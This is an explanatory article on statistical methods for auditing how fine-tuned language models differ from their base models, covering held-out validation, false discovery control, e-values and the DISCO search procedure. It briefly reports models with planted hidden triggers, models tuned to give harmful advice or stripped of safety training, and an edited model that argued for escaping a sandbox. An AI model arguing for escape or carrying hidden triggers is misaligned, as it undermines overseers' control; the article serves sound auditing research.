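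If a language model reads 40 answers and describes a trait that differs between the two models only by chance, testing the description on the same 40 answers will confirm it. On new answers, the expected gap is zero, so a test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of a false positive, however many traits the language model could have picked. Held-out data therefore reduce a search of unknown size to one test per description. This works only if the held-out answers don't influence the wording. If an auditor sees a description fail, softens it and tests it again on the same held-out answers, the 5% limit no longer applies.

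The held-out answers should also come from different prompts. New answers to the old prompts would guard against sampling noise, but the description might still be true only of those prompts. For example, if the tuned model recommends payday loans when asked one question about wedding costs, new answers to that question will keep supporting the description "the tuned model promotes expensive loans", even if the model doesn't promote them in answers to other questions.

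### Fixed cutoffs in early methods

Researchers used language models to describe differences between collections of text before they used them to compare pairs of models. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that takes two collections of text and a goal. Given patients' reports on two drugs and the goal of comparing side effects, it might output a description such as "patients on the first drug mention paranoia more often."

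*VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to two models answering the same prompts, and later diffing methods build on it. GPT-4o reads pairs of answers to 20 prompts, five prompts at a time, and proposes axes such as "formal to friendly". Two other models then judge which answer in each pair lies higher on an axis. They see every pair in both orders, and a verdict that depends on the order counts as a tie. Each pair scores 1, 0 or −1, and the average over all pairs is the axis's separability score. The system drops an axis if its separability score is below 0.05 or if the agreement between the two judges (Cohen's kappa) is below 0.2. It then looks for new axes in the pairs that the existing ones classify wrongly, usually for three rounds.

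On real conversations with Llama 3 70B and GPT-4, the resulting axes identified which model wrote which answer with 80% accuracy on held-out prompts. This is good evidence that the models differ, but it applies to the axes as a set. For a single axis, the cutoff of 0.05 can be far too lenient or far too strict, depending on the number of pairs. Suppose the models are identical and the judges pick a side in half of the pairs. With 100 pairs, the score will be at least 0.05 from zero about half the time. With 500 pairs, this happens about 12% of the time, and with 5,000 it almost never happens. At 5,000 pairs, the cutoff would also discard a score of 0.04, even though it is four standard errors from zero.

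### A procedure with a significance test

Pope and colleagues replace the cutoff with a significance test. They first sort prompts into contexts so that each description covers one subject. The prompts come from three banks. Persona has 135 categories, such as agreeableness or desire for power, each with 1,000 statements that the model might or might not endorse. In BOLD, the model completes the openings of Wikipedia sentences, which they group into 50 contexts. TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, in 15 contexts. They write each description from answers to one set of prompts and test it on answers to a separate set.

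For each context, GPT-5 reads 20 answers from each model and describes, in at most about 100 words, how the two sets differ in content. It is instructed to favor differences in meaning over style.

A cheaper model, Qwen3-Next 80B, then scores held-out answers, half from the tuned model and half from the base model. Its input is the description, a prompt and one answer, without the name of the model that wrote the answer. The score runs from 0 (the answer definitely fits the description of the tuned model) to 100 (it definitely fits the base model).

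If the description is right, the base model's answers should tend to score higher. The AUC measures how often a base-model answer outscores a fine-tuned one, and a Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together, gives the p-value. The test is one-sided because only higher scores for the base model would support the description. If the AUC is far below 0.5, the models differ, but in the opposite direction from the description. This sometimes happened on TruthfulQA, where GPT-5 described the kinds of mistakes each model made without making clear which model was more reliable. The auditor can swap the models in the description and treat the result as a hypothesis, but it needs its own test on new answers.

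Finally, Pope and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction at 5% to the p-values. (The procedure can also steer GPT-5 away from themes it has already covered, which requires a correction that works while tests are still arriving.)

### How many judgments a description needs

With $N$ judgments, half on each model's answers, and no ties among the scores, the variance of the estimated AUC under the null hypothesis is

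$$\frac{N+1}{3N^2} \approx \frac{1}{3N}$$

To detect an AUC that exceeds 0.5 by $\Delta$, the auditor therefore needs about

$$N \ge \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{3\Delta^2}, \qquad \Delta = \mathrm{AUC} - 0.5$$

For 80% power, Pope and colleagues give these numbers:

| AUC | Δ | Judgments at a threshold of 0.05 | Judgments at 0.05/135 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.12 | 144 | 412 |
| 0.63 | 0.13 | 122 | 351 |
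| 0.64 | 0.14 | 106 | 303 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 92 | 264 |
| 0.66 | 0.16 | 81 | 232 |

The stricter threshold is the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for the smallest of 135 p-values. The procedure sets looser thresholds for larger p-values, so the last column is conservative when many descriptions are true.

An AUC is easier to interpret for a trait that an answer either has or lacks. If the trait appears in a share $b$ of the base model's answers and $t$ of the tuned model's, a perfect scorer reaches

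$$\mathrm{AUC} = 0.5 + \frac{|t-b|}{2}$$

An AUC of 0.62 then corresponds to a gap of 24 percentage points. Many safety problems are much rarer. Suppose a tuned model gives harmful advice in 3.4% of its answers and the base model never does. The AUC is 0.517, and the formula requires about 7,100 judgments even at a threshold of 0.05. A few hundred would be enough if the scorer gave every harmless answer the same score, because ties reduce the variance, but scores scattered between 0 and 100 don't get this reduction.

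Sorting prompts by context makes a trait easier to detect when it is concentrated in one context. If 25 of the bank's 500 prompts concern money, and the tuned model gives harmful advice on 17 of those and on no others, the rate for money prompts is 68%. Within that context, the AUC rises to 0.84, and about 50 judgments are enough to detect the difference even at the strict threshold.

The auditor can also use the formula to decide how many prompts to hold out. Pope and colleagues had GPT-5 read 10, 20 or 30 answers from each model, and the number made little difference. For one heavily altered model, 114, 117 and 111 of the 135 descriptions passed, respectively. Since writing a description takes few answers and testing it takes many, most of the data should apparently go to testing. In the invented audit, if the auditor held out 100 of the 200 prompts and scored one answer per prompt from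 each model, the smallest AUC they could detect at a threshold of 0.05 would be 0.60. Holding out 160 prompts would lower that only to 0.58.

A small proposal set can miss the difference. If fine-tuning affected eight of the 200 prompts, a random 40 would contain none of them 16% of the time, while a random 100 would almost always contain at least one. Splitting the prompts into equal halves is therefore better when the auditor expects fine-tuning to have affected only a few of them. The auditor can also write descriptions from each half and test them on the other, so that no description is tested on answers used to write it, and then correct for all the tests together.

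### What the procedure found

Pope and colleagues first tested the procedure on planted differences. They gave a copy of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite a hidden instruction to answer as a person with one of 36 traits, such as being a Buddhist or wanting power. When the prompts concerned the planted trait, the procedure recovered it more than 99% of the time. When they concerned the other 35 subjects, it recovered a desire to influence the world in 88% of contexts, the highest rate, and opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model rarely expressed, in 10%, the lowest. A language model decided whether a description matched the planted trait. On a sample of 60, its decisions matched those of two of the researchers 83% and 77% of the time, and the two researchers agreed with each other 77% of the time.

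They then applied the procedure to three altered models. They compared a model that had learned step-by-step reasoning from DeepSeek-R1's outputs with its base (reasoning distillation). They changed ten facts directly in the weights of Llama 3 8B (knowledge editing). The last comparison used a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter (unlearning). The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs. (The paper's text swaps the BOLD and TruthfulQA figures for the first two models.)

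| Change to the model | Judgments per description | Persona, of 135 | BOLD, of 50 | TruthfulQA, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Knowledge editing | 200 | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Unlearning | 400 | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The edited model shows why open-ended descriptions are useful. The edits changed the results of a standard Persona test, which compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", by only about 1.5 percentage points on average. The descriptions revealed that the edited model often turned questions into psychological questionnaires and drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union. One of the ten edits had moved a man's place of death to Tirana, the capital of Albania, so some of this drift is probably a side effect of the edits.

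The unlearned model left more blanks and gave vaguer facts when completing BOLD's sentences, though none of the descriptions mentioned Harry Potter. The effect was weak, and the highest AUC was 0.644. It was not detected on Persona, whose statements are about values and so rarely expose gaps in a model's factual knowledge.

Pope and colleagues call the procedure highly reproducible because the choice of run explained only 0.02% of the variance in AUC. This shows the average AUC is stable, but each run produces new descriptions, so two runs can have the same average and still find different things. The number of descriptions that passed was less stable, averaging 41 with a standard deviation of 12 for the edited model on Persona.

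Subtle changes also depend on the scorer. When Pope and colleagues repeated the work with other models as scorers, the average number of descriptions per prompt bank that passed was:

| Change to the model | Qwen3-Next 80B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 53 | 53 | 45 |
| Knowledge editing | 29 | 14 | 17 |
| Unlearning | 3.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

All three scorers rank the changes in the same order, but the other two pass only about half as many descriptions of the edited model as Qwen does. On identical sets of descriptions of that model, Qwen's AUCs were significantly higher than either alternative's, so many of the extra descriptions Qwen passes are probably true ones that a weaker scorer couldn't confirm. The choice of scorer therefore belongs in the plan the auditor fixes in advance.

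### What a validated description means

A description that passes has helped a scorer tell the two models' answers apart on held-out prompts. Pope and colleagues caution that this doesn't make every clause true. An invented example is "the tuned model gives shorter answers and recommends riskier investments". If the tuned model's answers are much shorter, this description can pass easily even if the model's investment advice hasn't changed. GPT-5's descriptions often combine several claims like this because each additional cue can help the scorer.

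Splitting the description into single claims and testing each on held-out answers solves the problem, but it adds more tests to correct for. Rescoring shortened versions of the descriptions gives some idea of how much the details matter. For the distilled model's answers to statements about narcissism, the full description had an AUC of 0.900 and a one-sentence summary had an AUC of 0.746. A few summaries, though, did slightly better than the full descriptions.

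On narcissism prompts, the distilled model analyzed each statement step by step, while the base model endorsed or rejected it bluntly and digressed into anecdotes. The two models agreed with narcissistic statements about equally often. Someone who knew only that the procedure had validated a difference on these prompts could wrongly conclude that the distilled model had become more or less narcissistic.

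Even a description with a single claim can pass validation for the wrong reason. For example, if the tuned model gives shorter answers than the base model, a scorer's bias against short answers could help to validate "the tuned model gives careless advice".

Many descriptions also hold only for the prompts that produced them. Pope and colleagues check this by scoring each description on answers from other contexts. According to one description, the edited model recast entertainers as political figures, often with links to Albania or the Soviet Union. The description's AUC was 0.877 in its own context and 0.555 elsewhere. According to a more alarming description, drawn from statements about escaping a sandbox (a closed testing environment), the edited model treated sandboxing as imprisonment and more often argued for escape. The description's AUC was 0.584 in its own context and 0.492 elsewhere,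 which is no better than chance.

The procedure ends with a language model grouping the validated descriptions into themes, such as a greater willingness to justify harm. Readers are most likely to remember these themes, but nobody has tested them, and Pope and colleagues list this as future work. Until then, an auditor who wants to report a theme should treat it as a new description and test it on answers not already used for the theme or its component descriptions.

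### Repeated answers to the same prompt

The Mann–Whitney test treats every judgment as independent. This is reasonable on Persona, because Pope and colleagues drew one answer per prompt from each model. TruthfulQA has too few questions for that, so they drew between 20 and 100 answers to each question. With about 54 questions per context and 400 judgments per description for the unlearned model, there were at least seven judgments per question on average.

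This makes the test too lenient for a claim that goes beyond those questions. Suppose each model answers 20 held-out questions 10 times each, and the description fits some questions and is backwards on others. Suppose also that the true AUC averages 0.5 but varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.10. A Mann–Whitney test at the 5% level will pass the description about 10% of the time. At the threshold of 0.05/135, it will do so about ten times as often as it should, so a strict correction makes the problem relatively worse. Testing one average difference per question, as with misalignment rates, avoids this problem.

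### Why the unlearned model is not a control

Pope and colleagues say that their procedure doesn't report differences when there are none, because none of the 135 Persona descriptions passed for the unlearned model in any of three runs. This is encouraging, but three runs without a false positive would still occur 5% of the time if each run had a 63% chance of producing one.

The unlearned model also differs from its base, so any description that passes is hard to interpret. On TruthfulQA, two descriptions passed across the three runs. They could be false positives or small real effects, and the data are not enough to tell which.

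A control that compares a model with itself would show how many descriptions pass by chance. It would also test steps that the Mann–Whitney formula assumes were done correctly, such as the split by prompt and the blinding. Pope and colleagues estimate a cost of 8 to 10 cents per description, so one run with 135 descriptions would cost about $13, plus the cost of sampling the answers. If twenty runs produced no false positives, the upper limit on the share of runs with a false positive would be about 14%, with 95% confidence.

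### Keeping accuracy apart from frequency

An AUC combines how common a difference is with how reliably it points to one model. Kempf and colleagues, who write descriptions from 1,000 prompts and test them on 500 others, report the two separately. Their judge sees both answers to a prompt in random order and decides which one fits the description better, or that neither does. Frequency is the share of pairs in which the judge picks an answer, and accuracy is the share of those picks that match the model named in the description. With $n$ pairs, of which $n_+$ match and $n_-$ point the other way,

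$$f = \frac{n_+ + n_-}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc} = \frac{n_+}{n_+ + n_-}$$

Earlier work used a single score, equivalent in this notation to $(n_+ - n_-)/n = f(2\,\mathrm{acc}-1)$. Kempf and colleagues point out that this score is 0.1 both for a trait that appears in 10% of pairs and always identifies the right model, and for one that appears in every pair but identifies the right model only 55% of the time.

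The evidence for these two traits is also very different. If the models don't differ, each pick is a coin flip, and the number of standard errors from chance is about

$$z = (2\,\mathrm{acc}-1)\sqrt{fn}$$

With 500 pairs, $z$ is 7.1 for the rare trait and 2.2 for the common one. The difference in the common trait would probably not be significant after correcting for 40 descriptions.

Kempf and colleagues don't give p-values for their descriptions, but the published percentages are enough to calculate approximate ones. These four describe their model tuned on risky financial advice:

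| The tuned model… | Frequency | Accuracy | Picks for and against | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% | 17 and 0 | 0.000015 |
| promotes aggressive or rapid growth strategies | 3.4% | 82.4% | 14 and 3 | 0.013 |
| makes up facts | 39.1% | 71.3% | about 139 and 56 | below 0.000001 |
| gives much shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% | about 389 and 24 | below 0.000001 |

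The description about growth strategies has a higher accuracy than the one about made-up facts, but the evidence for it is much weaker because it rests on 17 pairs. It is one of 40 descriptions from a method that picks out features in the internal activity of another model reading the answers. A Bonferroni correction for 40 tests requires a p-value of 0.00125 or lower. The harmful-advice description easily meets this threshold, but the growth-strategies description does not. Ranking the descriptions by frequency would put harmful advice near the bottom, far below shorter answers, although it matters most for safety.

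Kempf and colleagues use the original 1,000 prompts to discard weak candidates before turning to the 500 test prompts. They group similar notes about the answers and drop a group if fewer than 65% of its notes point to the same model. The filter saves effort, but passing it is weak evidence of a difference. If the models were identical and the notes independent, a group of 20 notes would pass about 26% of the time.

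Held-out data can't reveal a difference that never appears in the answers. Kempf and colleagues investigated why their methods missed the model trained to assume that its user was a woman. The training had worked, since the assumption appeared when they asked the model what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 prompts seemed likely to elicit it. They drew 200 answers to each of the 57 from both models, and the assumption appeared in fewer than 7% of each model's answers, with no significant difference between them. A larger set of 513 promising prompts gave the same result.

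The judge also added noise. In advice about modest clothing in Morocco, it classified "especially for women" as an assumption about the user in one answer and as neutral in another. More samples or a better correction for multiple comparisons would not have helped much on those prompts. The auditor would have needed more questions like the one about the wedding to find this trait.

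## Testing while an agent is still searching

More questions like the one about the wedding might have exposed the hidden assumption, but someone has to think of them. An agent, here a language model that can send prompts and read the answers, can choose each new prompt based on earlier answers, so it can follow up hints in a way that a fixed prompt bank doesn't allow. But an auditor can't plan the statistical analysis of such a search in advance, because nobody knows how many differences the agent will test, and the agent can stop as soon as the results look good.

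Suppose the two models are identical and the agent has 10 turns. If it tests a new description on fresh answers each turn at the 5% level, it has a 40% chance of at least one false positive. If it instead retests one description each turn as answers accumulate, the chance is about 19%.

### Stopping on a lucky run

The 19% comes from optional stopping, which *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) describes roughly as stopping earlier than planned, for example because the results look good enough. The opposite, optional continuation, means collecting more data because the results are promising but inconclusive. An agent that decides after every batch whether to continue does both.

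Armitage, McPherson and Rowe showed in 1969 that repeating an ordinary test on accumulating data keeps raising the false positive rate, as *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) notes. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives the size of the effect for equally spaced looks at the data, along with a stricter threshold that corrects for it:

| Looks at the data | Chance of a false positive, testing at 0.05 each time | Threshold per look that keeps the total at 5% |
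|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.0294 |
| 5 | 14% | 0.0158 |
| 10 | 19% | 0.0106 |
| 20 | 25% | 0.0075 |

After 1,000 looks the chance of a false positive is 53%, and with unlimited looks a false positive is certain. The chance rises more slowly than it would for independent tests because each look reuses the earlier data.

Pocock applies the correction to a lymphoma trial that compared two drug combinations and was analyzed five times. By the last analysis, tumors had shrunk in 31 of 59 patients on one combination and 23 of 67 on the other, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. That would be significant in a single planned test, but it is above the threshold of 0.0158 for five analyses, and Pocock calls the result interesting but inconclusive.

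An auditor can use the same table if an agent will test one description at most 10 times, at equal intervals. The number of looks has to be fixed beforehand, because otherwise the procedure's overall error rate can't be calculated (*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated*, 2023). The table also doesn't help if the agent changes its description between looks.

### How a diffing agent searches

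Google DeepMind's diffing agents do change their descriptions. Each run begins with an everyday prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. The agent sends prompts to both models, gets up to five answers at a time from each, and reads them before deciding what to try next. It has 10 turns but can finish early. Its instructions are to explore broadly, turn any pattern into a hypothesis, look for prompts on which the hypothesis fails, and report "no difference found" unless the hypothesis survives. The instructions also include warnings about confirmation bias and small samples.

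The team scored the agents on planted behaviors by giving half a point for identifying the changed behavior and half for identifying its trigger, with partial credit for a description that was too narrow. In one test, a model avoided the letter "e" whenever the prompt contained quotation marks. An agent identified both parts, although only six of the 50 starting prompts contained quotation marks. In another, a model used British English for every English prompt. The agent noticed the British spelling and vocabulary but described the trigger too narrowly, and scored 0.75.

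The team also planted subtler changes, such as reversing a model's usual Python indentation when the prompt mentioned an animal. The diffing agent found the indentation change but not its connection with animals. An agent that could see only the altered model reported that nearly all the dogs and cats in its stories were called Barnaby. Agents with access to both models almost always scored better on these changes, because they could compare the models to see which oddities were new.

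The 5% significance level in the agent's instructions doesn't give the search a 5% error rate. The agent's only tools are for sending prompts and ending the run, so any p-value is its own estimate. Even a correct calculation would ignore the patterns that the agent looked for and didn't find. In the earlier example of identical models whose answers vary in 100 unrelated ways, five answers from each model to one prompt give a 70% chance that at least one trait differs significantly at the 5% level. (A split of four against none is enough, with a p-value of 0.048.)

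Checking the pattern on new prompts rules out most flukes, because a trait that stood out by chance on the first prompt has only about a 0.6% chance of standing out as strongly, and in the same direction, on the next. This probably explains much of the low false positive rate on identical models. But an agent that narrows a failed hypothesis and tries again gets another chance to find a pattern by luck, so the strength of its final evidence depends on how many versions it tried.

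### Evidence as winnings from a bet

A p-value is hard to update as data arrive. Three batches of answers that each have a p-value of 0.3 are no evidence of anything, but multiplying the p-values gives 0.027, which looks significant. An e-value is a measure of evidence designed to be multiplied. It can't be negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so large values are evidence against the null hypothesis.

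E-values can be understood through betting. Suppose a judge sees an answer from each model, in random order, and picks the more misaligned one. If the models are identical, it picks the tuned model's answer half the time. The auditor starts with \$1 and bets half the current money each time that the judge will pick the tuned model's answer, so a correct bet multiplies the money by 1.5 and a wrong one by 0.5. These multipliers average to 1, so the auditor can't expect to make money from identical models. If the judge picks the tuned model's answer 80% of the time, the money grows by about 20% per pair and typically reaches \$20 after about 16 pairs.

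The money at any point is an e-value. A result called Ville's inequality limits how often the auditor can get rich by luck:

$$P\left(\text{the money ever reaches } \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\right) \le \alpha$$

If the models are identical, the chance of ever reaching \$20 is at most 5%, however long the auditor keeps betting. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and stop at \$20 without raising the false positive rate above 5%. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulates a school trial with no real effect. When the results were checked 100 times, an ordinary test at the 5% level gave a false positive in 37.6% of simulated trials, while three versions of a betting test did so in about 2%. A test with a false positive rate this far below the permitted 5% usually needs more data to detect a real effect.

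The auditor doesn't have to design a bet from scratch. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, turn the p-value from each batch of answers into an e-value with the formula

$$E = \kappa\, p^{\kappa-1}$$

where $\kappa$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen in advance. If the null hypothesis is true and $p$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of $E$ is exactly 1. A smaller $\kappa$ is a more aggressive bet, which pays more for strong evidence and loses more when there is none:

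| p-value of the batch | E with κ = 0.2 | E with κ = 0.5 | E with κ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 0.05 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 16 | 3.2 |

With $\kappa=0.5$, three batches that each have a p-value of 0.01 give 5 × 5 × 5 = 125. Three batches with p-values of 0.3 give 0.76, a small loss.

A test that lets the auditor stop at any time is less sensitive than one with a fixed number of batches. An e-value of 125 guarantees an error rate of at most 1/125, or 0.8%. If the auditor had planned exactly three batches, Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, would have given 0.0001 for the same data.

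Multiplication is valid only if each batch is a fair test given everything that came before, so each batch needs new answers. The hypothesis also has to stay the same. If the agent changes "the tuned model promotes loans" to "the tuned model promotes loans to young people" after reading a batch, the bet on the new version starts again at \$1, and the batch that suggested the change can't count in its favor.

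### Many hypotheses at once

Betting solves the problem of stopping early on one hypothesis, but an agent that tests many hypotheses will still sometimes reach \$20 by luck. The e-BH procedure is the counterpart of the Benjamini–Hochberg method for e-values. With $K$ hypotheses, the auditor sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th e-value satisfies

$$E_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{k\,\alpha}$$

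and declares the top $k$ differences real. With 10 hypotheses and a false discovery rate of 5%, a lone discovery needs an e-value of 200. Two discoveries need at least 100 each, and five need at least 40 each. So one hypothesis with an e-value of 125 isn't enough, but two hypotheses at 125 both pass.

The guarantee has a short proof. If e-BH declares $R$ differences real, each has $E \ge K/(R\alpha)$, which rearranges to $1/R \le \alpha E/K$. Each false discovery adds $1/R$ to the share of discoveries that are false, so that share is at most the sum of $\alpha E/K$ over the true null hypotheses. There are at most $K$ true nulls, and each one's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share is at most $\alpha$. The proof does not require the tests to be independent, which matters because an agent's hypotheses tend to be closely related.

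A single batch will rarely be enough, so in practice the agent has to return to a promising hypothesis several times. With $\kappa=0.5$, an e-value of 200 requires a p-value of about 0.000006, while a lone p-value of 0.005 would pass the ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg method. Much of this gap comes from converting p-values to e-values, since a p-value of 0.005 becomes an e-value of only 7. Four batches with p-values of 0.01 each give a combined e-value of 625, well above 200.

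The proof also needs $K$ to be fixed before the search. Suppose an agent tests hypotheses one at a time at the 5% level and stops as soon as the latest e-value is large enough for the number tested so far, which means 20 for the first, 40 for the second and so on. An e-value that is large by chance early in the search then keeps the count small and the threshold low. In the worst case, with up to 10 hypotheses and no real differences, the chance of a false discovery is about 14%. The safe alternative is to set $K$ to the largest number of hypotheses the budget allows. If the budget allows 30 and the agent tests only 10, a lone discovery needs an e-value of 600 instead of 200.

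### DISCO

Madras and colleagues designed DISCO to use the number of hypotheses actually tested. It gains this by restricting what the agent can see. The search repeats these steps until the query budget runs out:

1. The agent proposes a new hypothesis or returns to one it has already tested.
2. It sends a batch of new prompts that bear on the hypothesis.
3. A statistical test turns the answers into a p-value.
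4. The formula converts the p-value into an e-value, which multiplies the hypothesis's running total.
5. If the total reaches a preset ceiling, or the hypothesis has used up its allowed number of batches, it is frozen and the agent can't test it again.

At the end, e-BH runs on the totals of all the hypotheses tested, frozen or not.

The restriction applies to step 1. The part of the agent that chooses hypotheses receives only the texts of the earlier hypotheses, how many batches each has had, and which coarse bin its total fell into after each batch. The main version has three bins: below 0.99, from 0.99 up to 50, and 50 or more. Because the chooser never receives the answers or the exact totals, it can't distinguish a false hypothesis with a total of 40 from one with a total of 2, so the difference can't influence how many other hypotheses it opens. Given the bins, the exact total of a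 false hypothesis is independent of the final count, which repairs the step in the proof that failed.

The remaining risk is that a false hypothesis reaches the ceiling. The chooser can see that event, so the theorem treats it separately:

$$\text{FDR} \le \alpha\,E_A + \bar K\,P_H$$

Here $E_A$ is the largest average total of a false hypothesis that stays below the ceiling, $P_H$ is the probability that a false hypothesis reaches the ceiling, and $\bar K$ is the largest possible number of hypotheses. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $\kappa=0.5$, a ceiling of 200, at most three batches per hypothesis and at most 30 hypotheses, $P_H$ is 0.00006 and the bound is 5.2%. With $\kappa=0.2$ and a ceiling of 50, $P_H$ is 0.0026 and the bound rises to about 12%. The auditor can compensate by running the final e-BH at a stricter level.

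The guarantee depends on two further assumptions. First, each answer depends only on its prompt, not on earlier prompts or answers. This holds for a fixed model that starts every conversation afresh, but not if the company replaces the model halfway through the search. Second, p-values follow a known distribution when the null hypothesis is true. Fisher's exact test on small counts gives p-values that are larger than necessary, but adding a random tie-breaker makes them uniform. If the auditor knows only that the p-values are valid, the general bound is $\alpha + \bar K/\text{ceiling}$, which is 20% for the first set of numbers above.

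### Measuring false discoveries without an answer key

To test the method, Madras and colleagues needed to know which discoveries were false. There is no complete list of any model's behaviors to check against, so they used replication. For every hypothesis that a method reported, they collected 100 new answers and computed a new p-value. The simplest estimate counts a discovery as false if this p-value is above 0.05, but that wrongly counts real effects as false when they are too small for 100 answers to confirm.

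The main estimate, named after the statistician John Storey, uses the fact that false discoveries should have new p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while real ones should rarely have a p-value above 0.5. The number of false discoveries is therefore about twice the number of p-values above 0.5. If three of 10 reported differences have new p-values above 0.5, about six are probably false. The estimate can be too high when a behavior is the opposite of its description, because those p-values cluster near 1 and doubling their number counts each of these false discoveries twice. The two estimates mostly agreed on average.

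The tests covered two text tasks and three image tasks. In one text task, the agent had to find dishes for which a model writes a longer recipe in French than in English. In the other, it had to find the conditions under which a model answers without hedging. The image tasks concerned right-handed people, mirror symmetry and the colors of cats.

Existing methods that rely on an agent's judgment, without a statistical test, had false discovery rates that ranged from about 40% to nearly 100% when averaged over all tasks. Asking the model to describe its own behavior was among the worst, with an estimated 93% of its text discoveries false. Rates were much lower in some cases, such as 8% for an agent that wrote its own edge cases in one version of the recipe task.

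Madras and colleagues then had each of these methods use half of its query budget for the search and half for testing the results on new answers, and applied e-BH with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The false discovery rates fell to around the target, but the methods made 36% fewer true discoveries on average. Some of that loss may come from halving the search budget. The false discovery rate stayed above 10% on a few image tasks, reaching 29% in one case. The researchers think this may be because some hypotheses were too vague to test properly.

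The table gives average results for three methods that build up e-values during the search and for the most careful of the older methods, an investigator agent that keeps a research log.

| Method | True discoveries, text | False discovery rate, text | True discoveries, image | False discovery rate, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent | 4.0 | 27% | 3.5 | 53% |
| Investigator agent, then e-BH | 3.0 | 2% | 2.4 | 10% |
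| e-BH during the search, with the count fixed in advance | 4.4 | 1% | 4.1 | 0% |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 0% | 6.9 | 1% |
| Each hypothesis judged alone, at an e-value of 10 | 7.9 | 1% | 5.9 | 1% |

DISCO made over 60% more true discoveries than the version with a fixed count, at the same target. It did almost no better on the symmetry task, where both made about one. The DISCO figures are averages over two versions, the three-bin version and one that shows the chooser the answers and exact totals but has a weaker guarantee. The three-bin version hides the answers from the chooser, yet it did better on text, with 8.9 true discoveries against 5.3.

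In the last row, declaring any hypothesis real once its own e-value reached 10, with no correction for the number of hypotheses, worked about as well as DISCO. But most of the hypotheses that the agents pursued in these tasks may have been true, which would leave few chances for a false discovery. In a simulation where real behaviors were rare, DISCO kept the false discovery rate at its target, but the uncorrected rule did not. An audit of a fine-tuned model could easily resemble the simulation. If an agent tests 50 descriptions, two of which are true, and accepts any that reaches an e-value of 20, it could report two or three false differences on average alongside the two real ones.

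DISCO's guarantee is also weaker than its 10% target suggests. The version of the theorem used in these experiments holds only if no false hypothesis reaches the ceiling, and the probability of that is about 97%. When the other 3% is included, the overall rate could be as high as about 13%, although the observed rates were far lower.

### Using DISCO on two models

All five tasks look for patterns in a single model, so DISCO's designers did not test it on behavioral diffs. The statistics remain valid if each batch of prompts goes to both models and the test compares their answers.

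In the invented audit, suppose an agent proposes that the tuned model recommends risky loans. A separate agent, which knows the description but not the earlier answers, writes 20 new prompts about money. The judge finds the behavior in 10 of the tuned model's 20 answers and 2 of the base model's 20. The one-sided p-value from Fisher's exact test is 0.007, and with $\kappa=0.5$ the e-value is 6.0. Two more batches with the same result bring the product of the e-values to about 218, using 60 answers from each model in all. If the agent tests 10 descriptions in all and the final e-BH runs at 5%, this description passes even if it is the only discovery.

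The auditor has to keep exploration and testing separate. A single diffing agent that reads the answers and then decides what to test next, like Google DeepMind's, breaks the rule about bins. The auditor could let the agent explore freely, then use a separate procedure to test every item on the agent's final list against new answers, as in the experiments with half the budget.

The result also applies only to the kind of prompts that the second agent writes. Madras and colleagues caution that a hypothesis may not hold for prompts generated in another way. For example, loans could come up often in an agent's questions about money but rarely in real users' questions.

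### One behavior, tested until the evidence is clear

An auditor who already knows which behavior matters needs to test only one hypothesis and can bet on it directly. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a test of this kind for companies that keep fine-tuning a model and for regulators who want to know whether a certified model has changed. The test needs only the models' answers and a program that scores each answer from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity.

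Both models answer the same stream of prompts. A small neural network $\varphi$ learns from past scores to give higher values to scores typical of the original model and lower values to those typical of the new one. If the next answers score $b$ for the original model and $b'$ for the new one, the test multiplies its money by

$$\frac{1+\varphi(b)-\varphi(b')}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

and reports a change when the money reaches \$20. The network trains on each pair of scores only after betting on it, so every bet is on new data. In contrast to an agent with a changing description, the network can change its bets without starting again, because the null hypothesis stays the same throughout: the two models' scores differ by no more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. The distance between them is the largest average gap in $\varphi$ that any network of the permitted kind could find. If this distance is at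 most $\epsilon$, the top of the fraction averages at most $1+\epsilon$, which is never more than $e^{\epsilon}$, so the bet doesn't make money on average.

Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, saved 10 versions of each, and compared each version's toxicity with the original's. For Llama 3, the test detected even the versions closest to the original within 2,000 samples in almost 80% of runs. Versions that had changed more took fewer samples, often a few hundred.

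As a control, they also compared answers that each original model gave with different random seeds. The false alarm rate stayed below 5% for all three models after up to 4,000 samples. With 24 runs per model, this means at most one false alarm per model, which on its own would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 20%. Ville's inequality is therefore a better reason to trust the 5% limit than this control.

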